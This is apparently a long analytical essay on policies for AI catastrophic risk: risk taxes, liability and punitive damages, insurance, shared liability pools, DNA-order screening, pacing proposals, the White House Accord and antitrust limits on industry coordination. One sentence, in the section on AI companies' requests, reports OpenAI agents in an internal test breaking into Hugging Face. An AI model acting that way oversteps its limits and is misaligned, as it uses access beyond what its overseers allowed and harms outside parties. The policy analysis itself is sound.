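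Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the old technology is safe, so people lose only growth by waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the world is already in danger, and that each extra year adds to the risk without necessarily teaching anyone anything. Whether to slow down therefore depends on how dangerous it is to stay with current technology compared with how much people can learn while they wait.

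Ord's estimates imply a risk of roughly 0.08% a year from nuclear war and engineered pandemics combined. Even if advanced AI would immediately end both dangers, delaying it by a year would add about 0.08 percentage points of risk from them. Someone who cared only about avoiding a global catastrophe should accept the delay if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Someone who also counted the people AI might save from disease would require a larger reduction, such as the 0.7 points in Jones's model.

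Customers do not have to lose much from a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer that first puts all its computers into safety research, then follows the same course of development it would have followed at full speed. Its computing capacity doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can keep up the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety research.

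Gan applies this plan to the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls to 8%, but customers receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of it at the start are enough to keep the risk below a ceiling of roughly 1% a month, and customers lose only 4%. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep the risk below that ceiling with only a year's delay.

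## Can taxes, liability and insurance make developers bear the cost?

A government that has decided how much safety is worth buying still has to get developers to provide it. In the opening example, a developer worth $500bn skips a $1bn precaution that would halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50tn catastrophe. It would buy the precaution only if it stood to lose at least $2tn in the catastrophe, which is four times what it is worth and more than any court could collect from it.

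### A tax on risk

A Pigouvian tax is due before anything goes wrong, so a company that could never pay for a catastrophe can still pay for the risk of one. The project's expected harm is about $50bn without the precaution and $25bn with it. If the tax equalled the expected harm, the developer would spend $1bn on the precaution to cut its tax by $25bn. But it would still owe $25bn on a project that earns it $10bn, and it cannot collect the $20bn that its users gain, so it would cancel the project. Society would then lose a net benefit of $4bn.

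The table compares this tax with some alternatives. The middle columns show what the project is worth to the developer after tax.

| Charge | Without the precaution | With the precaution | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.5bn | $8.75bn | Skips the precaution |
| Tax equal to all the expected harm to others | −$40bn | −$16bn | Cancels the project |
| The same tax, plus a $20bn payment for the users' gain | −$20bn | $4bn | Takes the precaution |
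| Tax equal to 5% of that harm | $7.0bn | $7.5bn | Takes the precaution |
| Tax only on harm from risk above 1 in 2,000 | −$15.25bn | $8.75bn | Takes the precaution |

Each of the last three options has a drawback. To pay for the users' gain, the government has to estimate it. The 5% tax is enough to make the developer buy this precaution. But if each further $1bn halved the remaining risk, the developer would stop after about $1bn, though spending $5.1bn would be best for society. Under the last tax, the developer would go ahead even if its users gained too little to justify the remaining risk. For a tax on harm to lead the developer to the right decisions about both how careful to be and whether to build at all, the developer must also receive the benefits.

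The full tax does less damage when safety is cheap. If each additional $1bn spent on precautions halved the risk, a developer that paid the full tax would spend $5.1bn on precautions, owe about $1.4bn in tax on the remaining risk and still make $3.4bn.

The tax authority needs an estimate of the risk, though a rough one may be enough. Under the full tax, the developer would prefer to take the precaution if the authority estimated the original risk at anything above about 1 in 33,000, a thirtieth of the true figure. The authority also has to be able to check whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it instead taxes something easier to measure, such as computing power, developers will use less computing but have no extra reason to use it safely.

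### Bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase questioned Pigou's approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that stopping a harmful activity also harms whoever benefits from it, and argued that the people involved could settle the matter by bargaining. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient result whichever side holds the rights.

Suppose the developer has a right to take the risk. The precaution would lower its profit by only $0.75bn, so everyone else would gain by paying it to take the precaution. Suppose instead that people have a right not to be put at risk. With the precaution, the developer and its users would together gain $28.75bn from the project, enough to compensate everyone for the remaining $24.75bn of expected harm. In both cases the project goes ahead with the precaution.

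Bargaining can work between a factory and its neighbour. With eight billion people, the first bargain fails because each person would rather let the others pay. The second fails because each person could refuse to consent without a larger share. The bargain creates only $4bn of value, or 50 cents a person, so one person who demanded $5bn would end it. Coase knew that bargaining is usually costly, and concluded that the choice of legal rule matters a great deal when it is.

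### A tax or a limit?

A government can also limit a dangerous activity directly. If it knew all the costs and benefits, a tax and a limit would give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the government does not know how much compliance will cost firms.

Suppose the government wants laboratories to cut a risky activity by 10 units. It expects the first unit to cost them $1m, the second $2m, and so on up to the tenth, which would cost $10m and prevent $10m of harm. It can order a cut of 10 units, or it can tax the laboratories $10m for every unit they don't cut. If each unit turns out to cost $3m more than expected, the laboratories still cut 10 units under the order, but they cut only 7 under the tax, because cutting the eighth would cost $11m and paying the tax on it costs $10m.

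| Harm prevented by each further unit | Best cut | Loss from the limit | Loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by $0.1m | 7.3 units | $4.1m | $0.04m |
| Falls by $4m | 9.4 units | $0.9m | $14.4m |

The tax is better in the first row because the tenth unit prevents hardly more or less harm than the seventh, so it makes sense to do less when costs are high. In the second row, stopping at 7 units leaves some very harmful activity in place. In general, the advantage of the tax is

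σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the cost error, c is how fast the cost of each further unit rises, and b is how fast the harm it prevents falls. A limit is better when b is larger than c.

Weitzman's test favours a limit over a tax when a technology becomes far more dangerous beyond a known point. The argument for a limit is weaker if nobody knows where that point is, because each step then adds a similar amount of expected harm. It is also weaker for separate experiments that each carry the same small chance of an accident, since the hundredth adds about as much risk as the first.

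A race between developers is another reason to prefer a limit to a tax. In Gan's main example, each of three developers loses about $55bn if it waits a month and the others don't. To slow them as much as a common rule would, a government would have to tax each developer about $53bn for every month it saved. To set that tax, the government would need to know what winning is worth to them, which Gan could only infer. It could impose a limit on all three without this information.

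### Suing after the harm

With liability, the government doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance. The developer, which usually knows most about its product, works out what it might have to pay and takes care accordingly. But it has little reason to consider damages beyond what it can pay.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, applying this point to AI companies. In Ball's example, a criminal uses a model from Anthropic, which he valued at $800bn, to do $5tn of damage, and Anthropic becomes insolvent long before it has paid. Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent such harm if doing so has real costs today.

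Baker agreed about the problem but thought "little incentive" too vague. He assumed that the attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance and that the company could lose $400bn, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish anyway. Preventing the attack would then be worth $40m to the company and $500m to society. In his model, every dollar of safety spending removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The company would spend $13.3m, leaving the world with about $109m of expected harm. The best amount for society would be $35.2m, which would leave $8.7m.

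The company in this model bears only 8% of the loss but spends 38% of the ideal amount, because the first precautions are the most effective. In the $50tn example, the developer spends nothing. A limited balance sheet therefore matters less when cheap precautions are available.

### Charging for the near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to charge companies for catastrophes whose damages they could never pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, finds two main faults in American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages (sums beyond compensation).

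In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which he compares with blasting and keeping a tiger. People who do either must pay for injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, courts would have to judge whether a company had done enough safety research. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the company, but Shavell showed that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes may take less care under strict liability than under negligence.

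Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages to deal with that weakness. Developers would pay for the risk of an uncompensable catastrophe early, when the same danger causes a smaller harm.

Suppose the fault that could cause the $50tn catastrophe also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $100m of damage, and the $1bn precaution halves both chances. If the developer only had to compensate the victims of the smaller accident, the precaution would save it another $5m, and it still wouldn't buy it. If a court added $15bn in punitive damages, which the developer could pay, the precaution would save it another $750m, and it would buy it. To charge the developer for the whole catastrophic risk, the court would have to award about $495bn, almost everything the developer has.

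The $15bn award would be 150 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, so Weil's proposal would need a substantial change in the law.

A company might also prevent near misses without removing the danger, by training a model to avoid small, embarrassing failures while leaving the flaw that might cause a disaster. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted this objection and replied that the award should depend heavily on how much reducing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. If measures that halved the near misses lowered the catastrophic risk by only 5%, the award should be roughly a tenth of what it would be if both fell by half. But a court would have to estimate that relationship for an event that has never happened.

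Weil named two other limits in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Punitive damages cannot work for dangers that give no warning. Courts also cannot reasonably hold a company responsible when its breakthrough leads rivals to hurry and one of them causes a disaster. The second limit is serious because, in Gan's model, racing for the prize creates much of the danger.

Lawyers disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, because it makes companies pay for the risks they create.

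### Who caused it, and when?

A victim usually has to show who caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to check their claims or establish liability. Courts have sometimes found ways round missing evidence. In 1980 California's highest court allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, to sue its makers without showing which company had made the pills. Each maker was to pay according to its share of the market. This was fair because the pills were alike, but AI systems can differ greatly in safety.

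Misuse is a harder case because someone other than the developer chose to do the damage. Developers might withdraw useful products if they had to pay for every crime their customers committed, but they would have little financial reason to add safeguards if they paid for none. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies overseen by the government should certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

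Shielding certified developers from liability would replace the threat of damages with an inspector's judgement. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, warned that developers would pay their own inspectors, as borrowers pay credit-rating agencies, and that inspectors would need strong legal powers to get the information. He preferred rules against particular kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. The leniency of Chile's competing car inspectors supports his worry about who pays. However, damages that exceed a company's value are a weak deterrent too, so for the largest harms the public would lose little protection if certification replaced liability.

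Delay weakens liability further. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats $1bn of damages due in 20 years like $149m today. By then, its managers may have left and its shareholders may have sold their shares. GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl in 1962, more than 20 years before the largest American cut in leaded petrol.

Requiring all developers to buy the same insurance could protect large companies from new competitors. A policy costing $10m a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earned $100m, but only a thousandth if it earned $10bn. However, small companies have less to lose in a lawsuit, so exempting them would leave the public with almost no protection if their products were just as dangerous. Weil proposes making insurance requirements grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) notice of a talk he gave.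 Under that rule, a small company with a harmless product would pay little.

Open-weight models need different treatment because their developers cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it, and earn nothing from many of its users. Full liability for misuse could stop developers from releasing such models. That would be good if a model made a catastrophe much more likely, but a loss if it mainly helped researchers and small businesses.

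### Paying before deployment

Collecting money in advance avoids having to recover it from a bankrupt company. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes that a developer deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed the system without a safety certificate, so the penalty would not depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe to collect it.

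Tan calculates that the liability has to equal twice the loss each of two rivals would suffer in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the system costs $10bn to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side $100bn. Without the liability, a side prefers to deploy first if the system is worth more than $12.5bn. With a liability of $200bn, it waits until the system is worth $62.5bn, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two sides together.

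In the formula, the developer loses the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance. But under the scheme Tan describes, a developer that deploys without a certificate loses the deposit even if nothing goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, a deposit of $40bn would have the same effect as a 20% chance of losing $200bn. The smaller deposit makes the scheme more practical, although the scheme then relies even more on the certificates.

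Tan admits that no one could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the scheme mainly for disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still make developers wait longer. But a side that expected winning to bring total dominance might accept losing its deposit.

His second remedy is to share the prize. If S is the share of the system's value that goes to the side that comes second, the necessary share is

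S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where π is the chance that the system is safe, D the loss to each side and I the cost of deployment. With the same figures, S is 40%. If the disaster were twice as costly, it would be 44%. At 50% neither side would gain anything by being first, so each might wait for the other to pay for deployment.

Tan suggests a windfall clause, which is a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. This would discourage racing less if the money went to the general public instead of the rival. If the winner gave 40% to the public, a side would prefer to go first once the system was worth about $21bn, compared with $62.5bn if the rival received that share, because coming second would still bring it nothing. Rival companies could exchange shares or agree to split profits, subject to competition law, but rival states could hardly divide a military advantage.

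Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published another plan for making competitors share losses. Under "shared residual liability", frontier AI companies would jointly pay for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could afford. Suppose there are five companies worth $500bn each. The $1bn precaution would save each company $0.25bn in expected losses, or $1.25bn in total, so the five would buy it together even though none would buy it alone. They might still try to free ride, though five companies can reach an agreement far more easily than eight billion people. The plan would also make a careful company pay for a careless one's mistakes.

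### What nuclear power shows about a shared pool

The American nuclear power industry has used a shared liability pool for decades. When the industry began in the 1950s, its supporters said companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. Congress provided one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now covers reactors licensed up to the end of 2065.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Each plant must have $500m of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute up to $158.0m for each reactor, which brings the total to $15.5bn. A 5% surcharge raises the total to $16.3bn, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay for the rest.

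In return, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The pool also pays when the responsible company has no money left. But it might pay slowly, because owners contribute at most $24.7m per reactor each year and would take more than six years to pay the full amount.

No accident has yet exhausted the first layer. Claims after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71m in today's money. But the Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90bn of damage to the Japanese public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American liability limit for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8bn, about half as much.

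The Act does more to compensate victims than to encourage care. After a large accident at one reactor, its owner pays the same $158.0m contribution as the owner of every other reactor. The owner also loses a valuable plant, which gives it a strong reason to prevent accidents, but that reason doesn't grow with the number of people living nearby. Their safety depends largely on regulation. The pool also gives owners a reason to watch one another, and after Three Mile Island they founded an organisation to inspect each other's plants. They might have done so anyway, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

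Economists disagree about how large a subsidy the limit provides. The subsidy is the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for the cover that owners must have, but nobody sells full cover, so its premium has to be estimated.

The US Energy Information Administration estimated the subsidy at about $30m a year for each reactor, or $3bn for the whole industry, in 1991 dollars, according to Grist. The Congressional Budget Office later used two government studies to estimate that the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. For a large reactor that produces 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $70 each, that is less than $6m a year. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how likely a very large accident is.

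The economist Geoffrey Rothwell, quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, concluded that there had been no direct subsidy. He was right that the government had not had to pay accident victims under the liability limit, but the limit gives reactor owners free insurance, which has value even if they never claim on it.

A subsidy may be justified if nuclear power brings benefits, such as cleaner air, that its owners cannot charge for. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, wrote that investors generally choose good technologies if they face the full consequences. By that standard, paying for clean electricity would be better than limiting liability, because it would reward the benefit without making accidents cheaper for the owner.

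### Insurance for dangerous pathogens

Some laboratories have made influenza viruses more transmissible between mammals to learn how a pandemic might begin, but an accident in this research could start one. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed adding the price of this risk to the cost of the research. The price could come from an official risk assessment or from compulsory liability insurance. Funders would then compare each project's scientific value with its full cost to society.

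This charge avoids the problem with a full tax, which stopped the $50tn project because a private developer ignores its users' gains. A public funder is supposed to count the benefits of research to everyone, so it can approve an expensive project if the knowledge is valuable enough. The charge would also encourage scientists to use safer methods, such as studying a weakened strain that carries a lower premium.

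Insurers would struggle to set a premium because estimates of the risk differ so widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of research on virulent, transmissible flu viruses in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic that killed between 20 million and 1.4 billion people. That is an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths a year. At $1m per death, the fair premium would be between $2bn and $1.4tn a year, and even the lowest figure would end almost any project. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did some of the experiments, thought they would cause a pandemic far less than once in a billion years. At that rate, the fair premium would be less than $1.4m a year, even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people.

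An insurer would have no past claims to settle this disagreement. It also could not pay for a billion deaths, so it would cap its cover and charge only for losses up to the cap. If a laboratory had to buy $1bn of cover and the chance of a pandemic was 0.1%, the fair premium would be $1m. The public would still bear the rest of the risk. An official charge based on the whole expected harm would avoid this limit, but officials would have to decide which experts to believe.

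### AI insurance and law in late 2026

AI insurance has the same limit. If a developer had $1bn of cover against the 1 in 1,000 catastrophe, the $1bn precaution would reduce the fair premium by only $500,000, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it. Insurers can still improve safety by requiring cheap precautions against ordinary accidents.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds for larger losses. Investors put up money and receive interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster occurs. Developers would pay more interest if investors thought them careless. The bonds could raise more money than insurers alone can offer, but a bond would have to cover nearly $2tn before a developer could save enough interest to pay for the precaution. Investors have so far put only tens of billions of dollars into catastrophe bonds, which cover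 hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters.

Many ordinary insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson pool covers those, and AI has no such pool. Businesses that lose their cover may ask developers to promise to compensate them for losses, which would return some of the cost to the companies best able to reduce the risk.

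Legislators have mostly avoided making developers liable for catastrophes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law caps penalties at $1m and, unlike a bill vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on liability. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that critics said would give developers almost total protection from liability. By May 2026, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily, the company was backing a different bill, which would require safety plans and yearly outside audits.

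The European Union has gone further for ordinary harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defects even if nobody was negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, which could be a large part of the damage from a cyberattack. The European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

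American courts are deciding how older law applies to AI. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. Unlike lawsuits over a diffuse harm, these cases have named victims and written records of what the chatbots told them.

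## Can rules or agreements hold back every rival at once?

Taxes and liability leave each developer to decide how fast to go. A government can instead set one limit for all of them, or they can try to agree on one themselves. The case for a common limit is that a developer slowing down alone loses a lot but removes little of the danger.

### When only one developer slows down

In Gan's main example, three racing developers each spend half of their computing on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan calculates that if one developer alone cut its share to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its rivals would cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. If all three cut their shares to 0.06%, the risk would fall to 6%.

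Each developer causes a third of the hazard, so restraining one can remove little more than that third. If its rivals carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 61%. The rest of the fall comes from the rivals' response. With one competitor out of the running, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from one in three to about one in two, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. Even so, it will wait a month only if doing so cuts the hazard by about 7.6%, compared with 8.3% earlier.

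The next table applies Gan's formulas to developers that each have a business worth $1tn and compete for a $3tn prize. The last column accounts for the risk of catastrophe and the cost of waiting.

| | Chance of catastrophe | The developer's chance of the prize | What it can expect to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 33% | $480bn |
| It slows down alone | 57% | 1% | $375bn |
| All three slow down | 6% | 33% | $1.6tn |

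A selfish developer would refuse to slow down alone, even though slowing down would raise its chance of survival from 25% to 43%. It would gain most from a rule that made its rivals slow down too. A promise by all three developers to slow down would not be enough, because each could then do better by speeding up again.

Milder restraint has the same weakness. If one developer cut its research share to 10%, the risk would fall to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did so. Rivals may even speed up in response. With three developers, a small cut by one has this effect if the prize is worth less than three times each developer's own business.

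### Publishing everything

Gan's developers would also keep to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, but real publication would fall short of that, and even a short delay would bring back part of the race. With Gan's figures, withholding findings for three months would raise a developer's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%, a gain worth roughly $155bn. Releasing a model's weights is not enough either, because a company can publish last year's model while it trains the next one in secret.

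Gan's result also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever developers do. If no company could keep a lead, investors might pay for less computing power, which would slow progress further. Gan's model leaves out the danger that published findings could help someone build a weapon.

### Screening orders for DNA

A common rule is easier to establish when obeying it is cheap. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Suppose screening adds $5 to the cost of a $100 order. Honest customers get the same DNA either way, so a company that screens loses some of them to a cheaper rival that doesn't. If every company had to screen, all their costs would rise by about $5 per order and none would lose customers by screening.

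Several large DNA suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. They may have done so out of conscience, or because one attack with mail-order DNA could ruin the industry. But screening is a weakest-link problem. If eight of ten suppliers screen perfectly, a terrorist can still order from either of the other two, so screening 80% of the market can give much less than 80% of the protection.

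Screening can also fail at companies that do it. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the fragments. A rule that only required companies to screen would leave them free to buy the cheapest software and ask few questions, so the authorities would have to test companies' screening with orders like these.

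Governments have moved slowly. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, which rewarded careful companies but left private buyers free to use suppliers that didn't. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in 2026 would require American suppliers to screen.

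A national law requiring companies to screen DNA orders can cover foreign companies if it applies to every order delivered in the country, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules reached countries outside the treaty. It would not stop a buyer in a country without such a law. Laboratories can also buy machines that let them make DNA themselves, so the manufacturers would have to build screening into those machines.

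### What AI companies have asked for

Screening slows honest customers very little, whereas a limit on the pace of AI would hold back the product itself. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic nevertheless asked for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first.

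Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but companies would still compete to develop those capabilities internally. It also wouldn't prevent incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI agents running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

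Amodei was more specific on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them as follows:

- Frontier developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
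- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop a model that passed a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months, and each one doubles the pace of its research. If the developer had to work without the new model for the first three months, the next would take 7.5 months instead of six. If each new model made research ten times as fast, the next would take 8.7 months. So the wait delays progress more when AI does more of the research, which is when Amodei most fears losing control. But a developer might avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into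 several small ones.

The last principle could slow development much more or hardly at all, depending on its thresholds, which Amodei did not specify. He preferred thresholds to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to check, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

Anthropic also began a trial of its own 14-day waiting period. According to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The theory predicts this difference, because a developer that waits alone falls behind. A short wait would also suit a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much.

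The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The pauses earlier in the year had followed visible failures, but Amodei said no incident had prompted this one. That makes this pause somewhat better evidence of caution for the public's sake. The sacrifice was still small, since Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and had released new frontier models earlier in November.

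### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing any problems.

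The Accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but for now the Accord has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Companies also don't have to publish their test results.

The Accord does not limit speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race because each developer would still gain as much from hurrying. This follows almost directly from how Gan set up the model, but the model also gives an idea of how much audits could reduce the risk. If audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though developers would also race faster. That is a slightly larger fall than one developer could achieve by slowing down alone. Under a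 common rule, with the same share used for safety, the risk would be 4%.

The Accord does not require a fivefold increase in safety work. Its value depends on what auditors find and whether boards act on it. An audit that reveals a broken safeguard could prevent an accident without slowing anyone, which is presumably why six competitors were willing to sign.

### Does any law limit speed?

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. A company that could not sell a dangerous model in Europe would have less reason to hurry, but it could still train the next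 one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 combines safety plans with yearly outside audits.

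| Measure | Binding? | Main requirements | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Monitoring and audits | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | None, but officials can stop sales |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | By statute | Safety plans and outside audits | None |
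| Amodei's proposal | Not yet law | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and power to stop training |
| Gan's common rule | Theoretical | The same research share for every developer | Direct |

These laws may still slow a careless company a little, because tests and audits take time. They also stop it from gaining an advantage by skipping those tests and audits. But a developer can meet every requirement and then put all its spare computers into capability research.

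Paperwork is a weak safeguard if companies treat it as a formality. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy. He expects a company could satisfy a reporting rule without becoming safer, and doubts that tests will have much effect unless someone can act on the results. He also reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their secrets.

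Audits can also fail when companies choose their own auditors, because they can shop for lenient ones. This problem undermined car inspections in Chile. A legal framework that Anthropic proposed, described by The Decoder, would prevent this by requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer and by setting up a system to rate and assign them.

The second essay came out shortly before the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Some proposed federal laws would prevent states from passing their own. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes giving companies that comply any protection from lawsuits.

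### May competitors agree to slow down?

Until a law exists, companies that want a common rule have to write it themselves, and American antitrust law makes that legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

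Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

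The suspicion has some basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to delay had apparently protected the industry and harmed people who breathed the exhaust.

Competitors can still write technical safety standards together and form joint research ventures, which courts judge by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of such a venture also face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit. Sharing news of a security flaw is usually safe if they don't discuss prices or business plans. Agreeing to limit how much research each company does would be much riskier. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

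Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

The companies don't need an antitrust waiver to ask for a law. American courts protect competitors that lobby the government together, even if the law they want would hurt their rivals. If Congress set the limit, each company would be obeying the government instead of a private agreement. A waiver is useful mainly for the period before a law passes, and for technical details that the companies understand better than officials.

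### Would pacing protect the leaders?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would do the public more harm than good. Small companies would struggle to afford the new obligations, and the leading companies could spend less on training without fear that a competitor would overtake them. The plan's real target might be cheap open-source models, which threaten the leaders' business. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1bn over five years to evaluate it, and that Accenture is therefore hardly independent.

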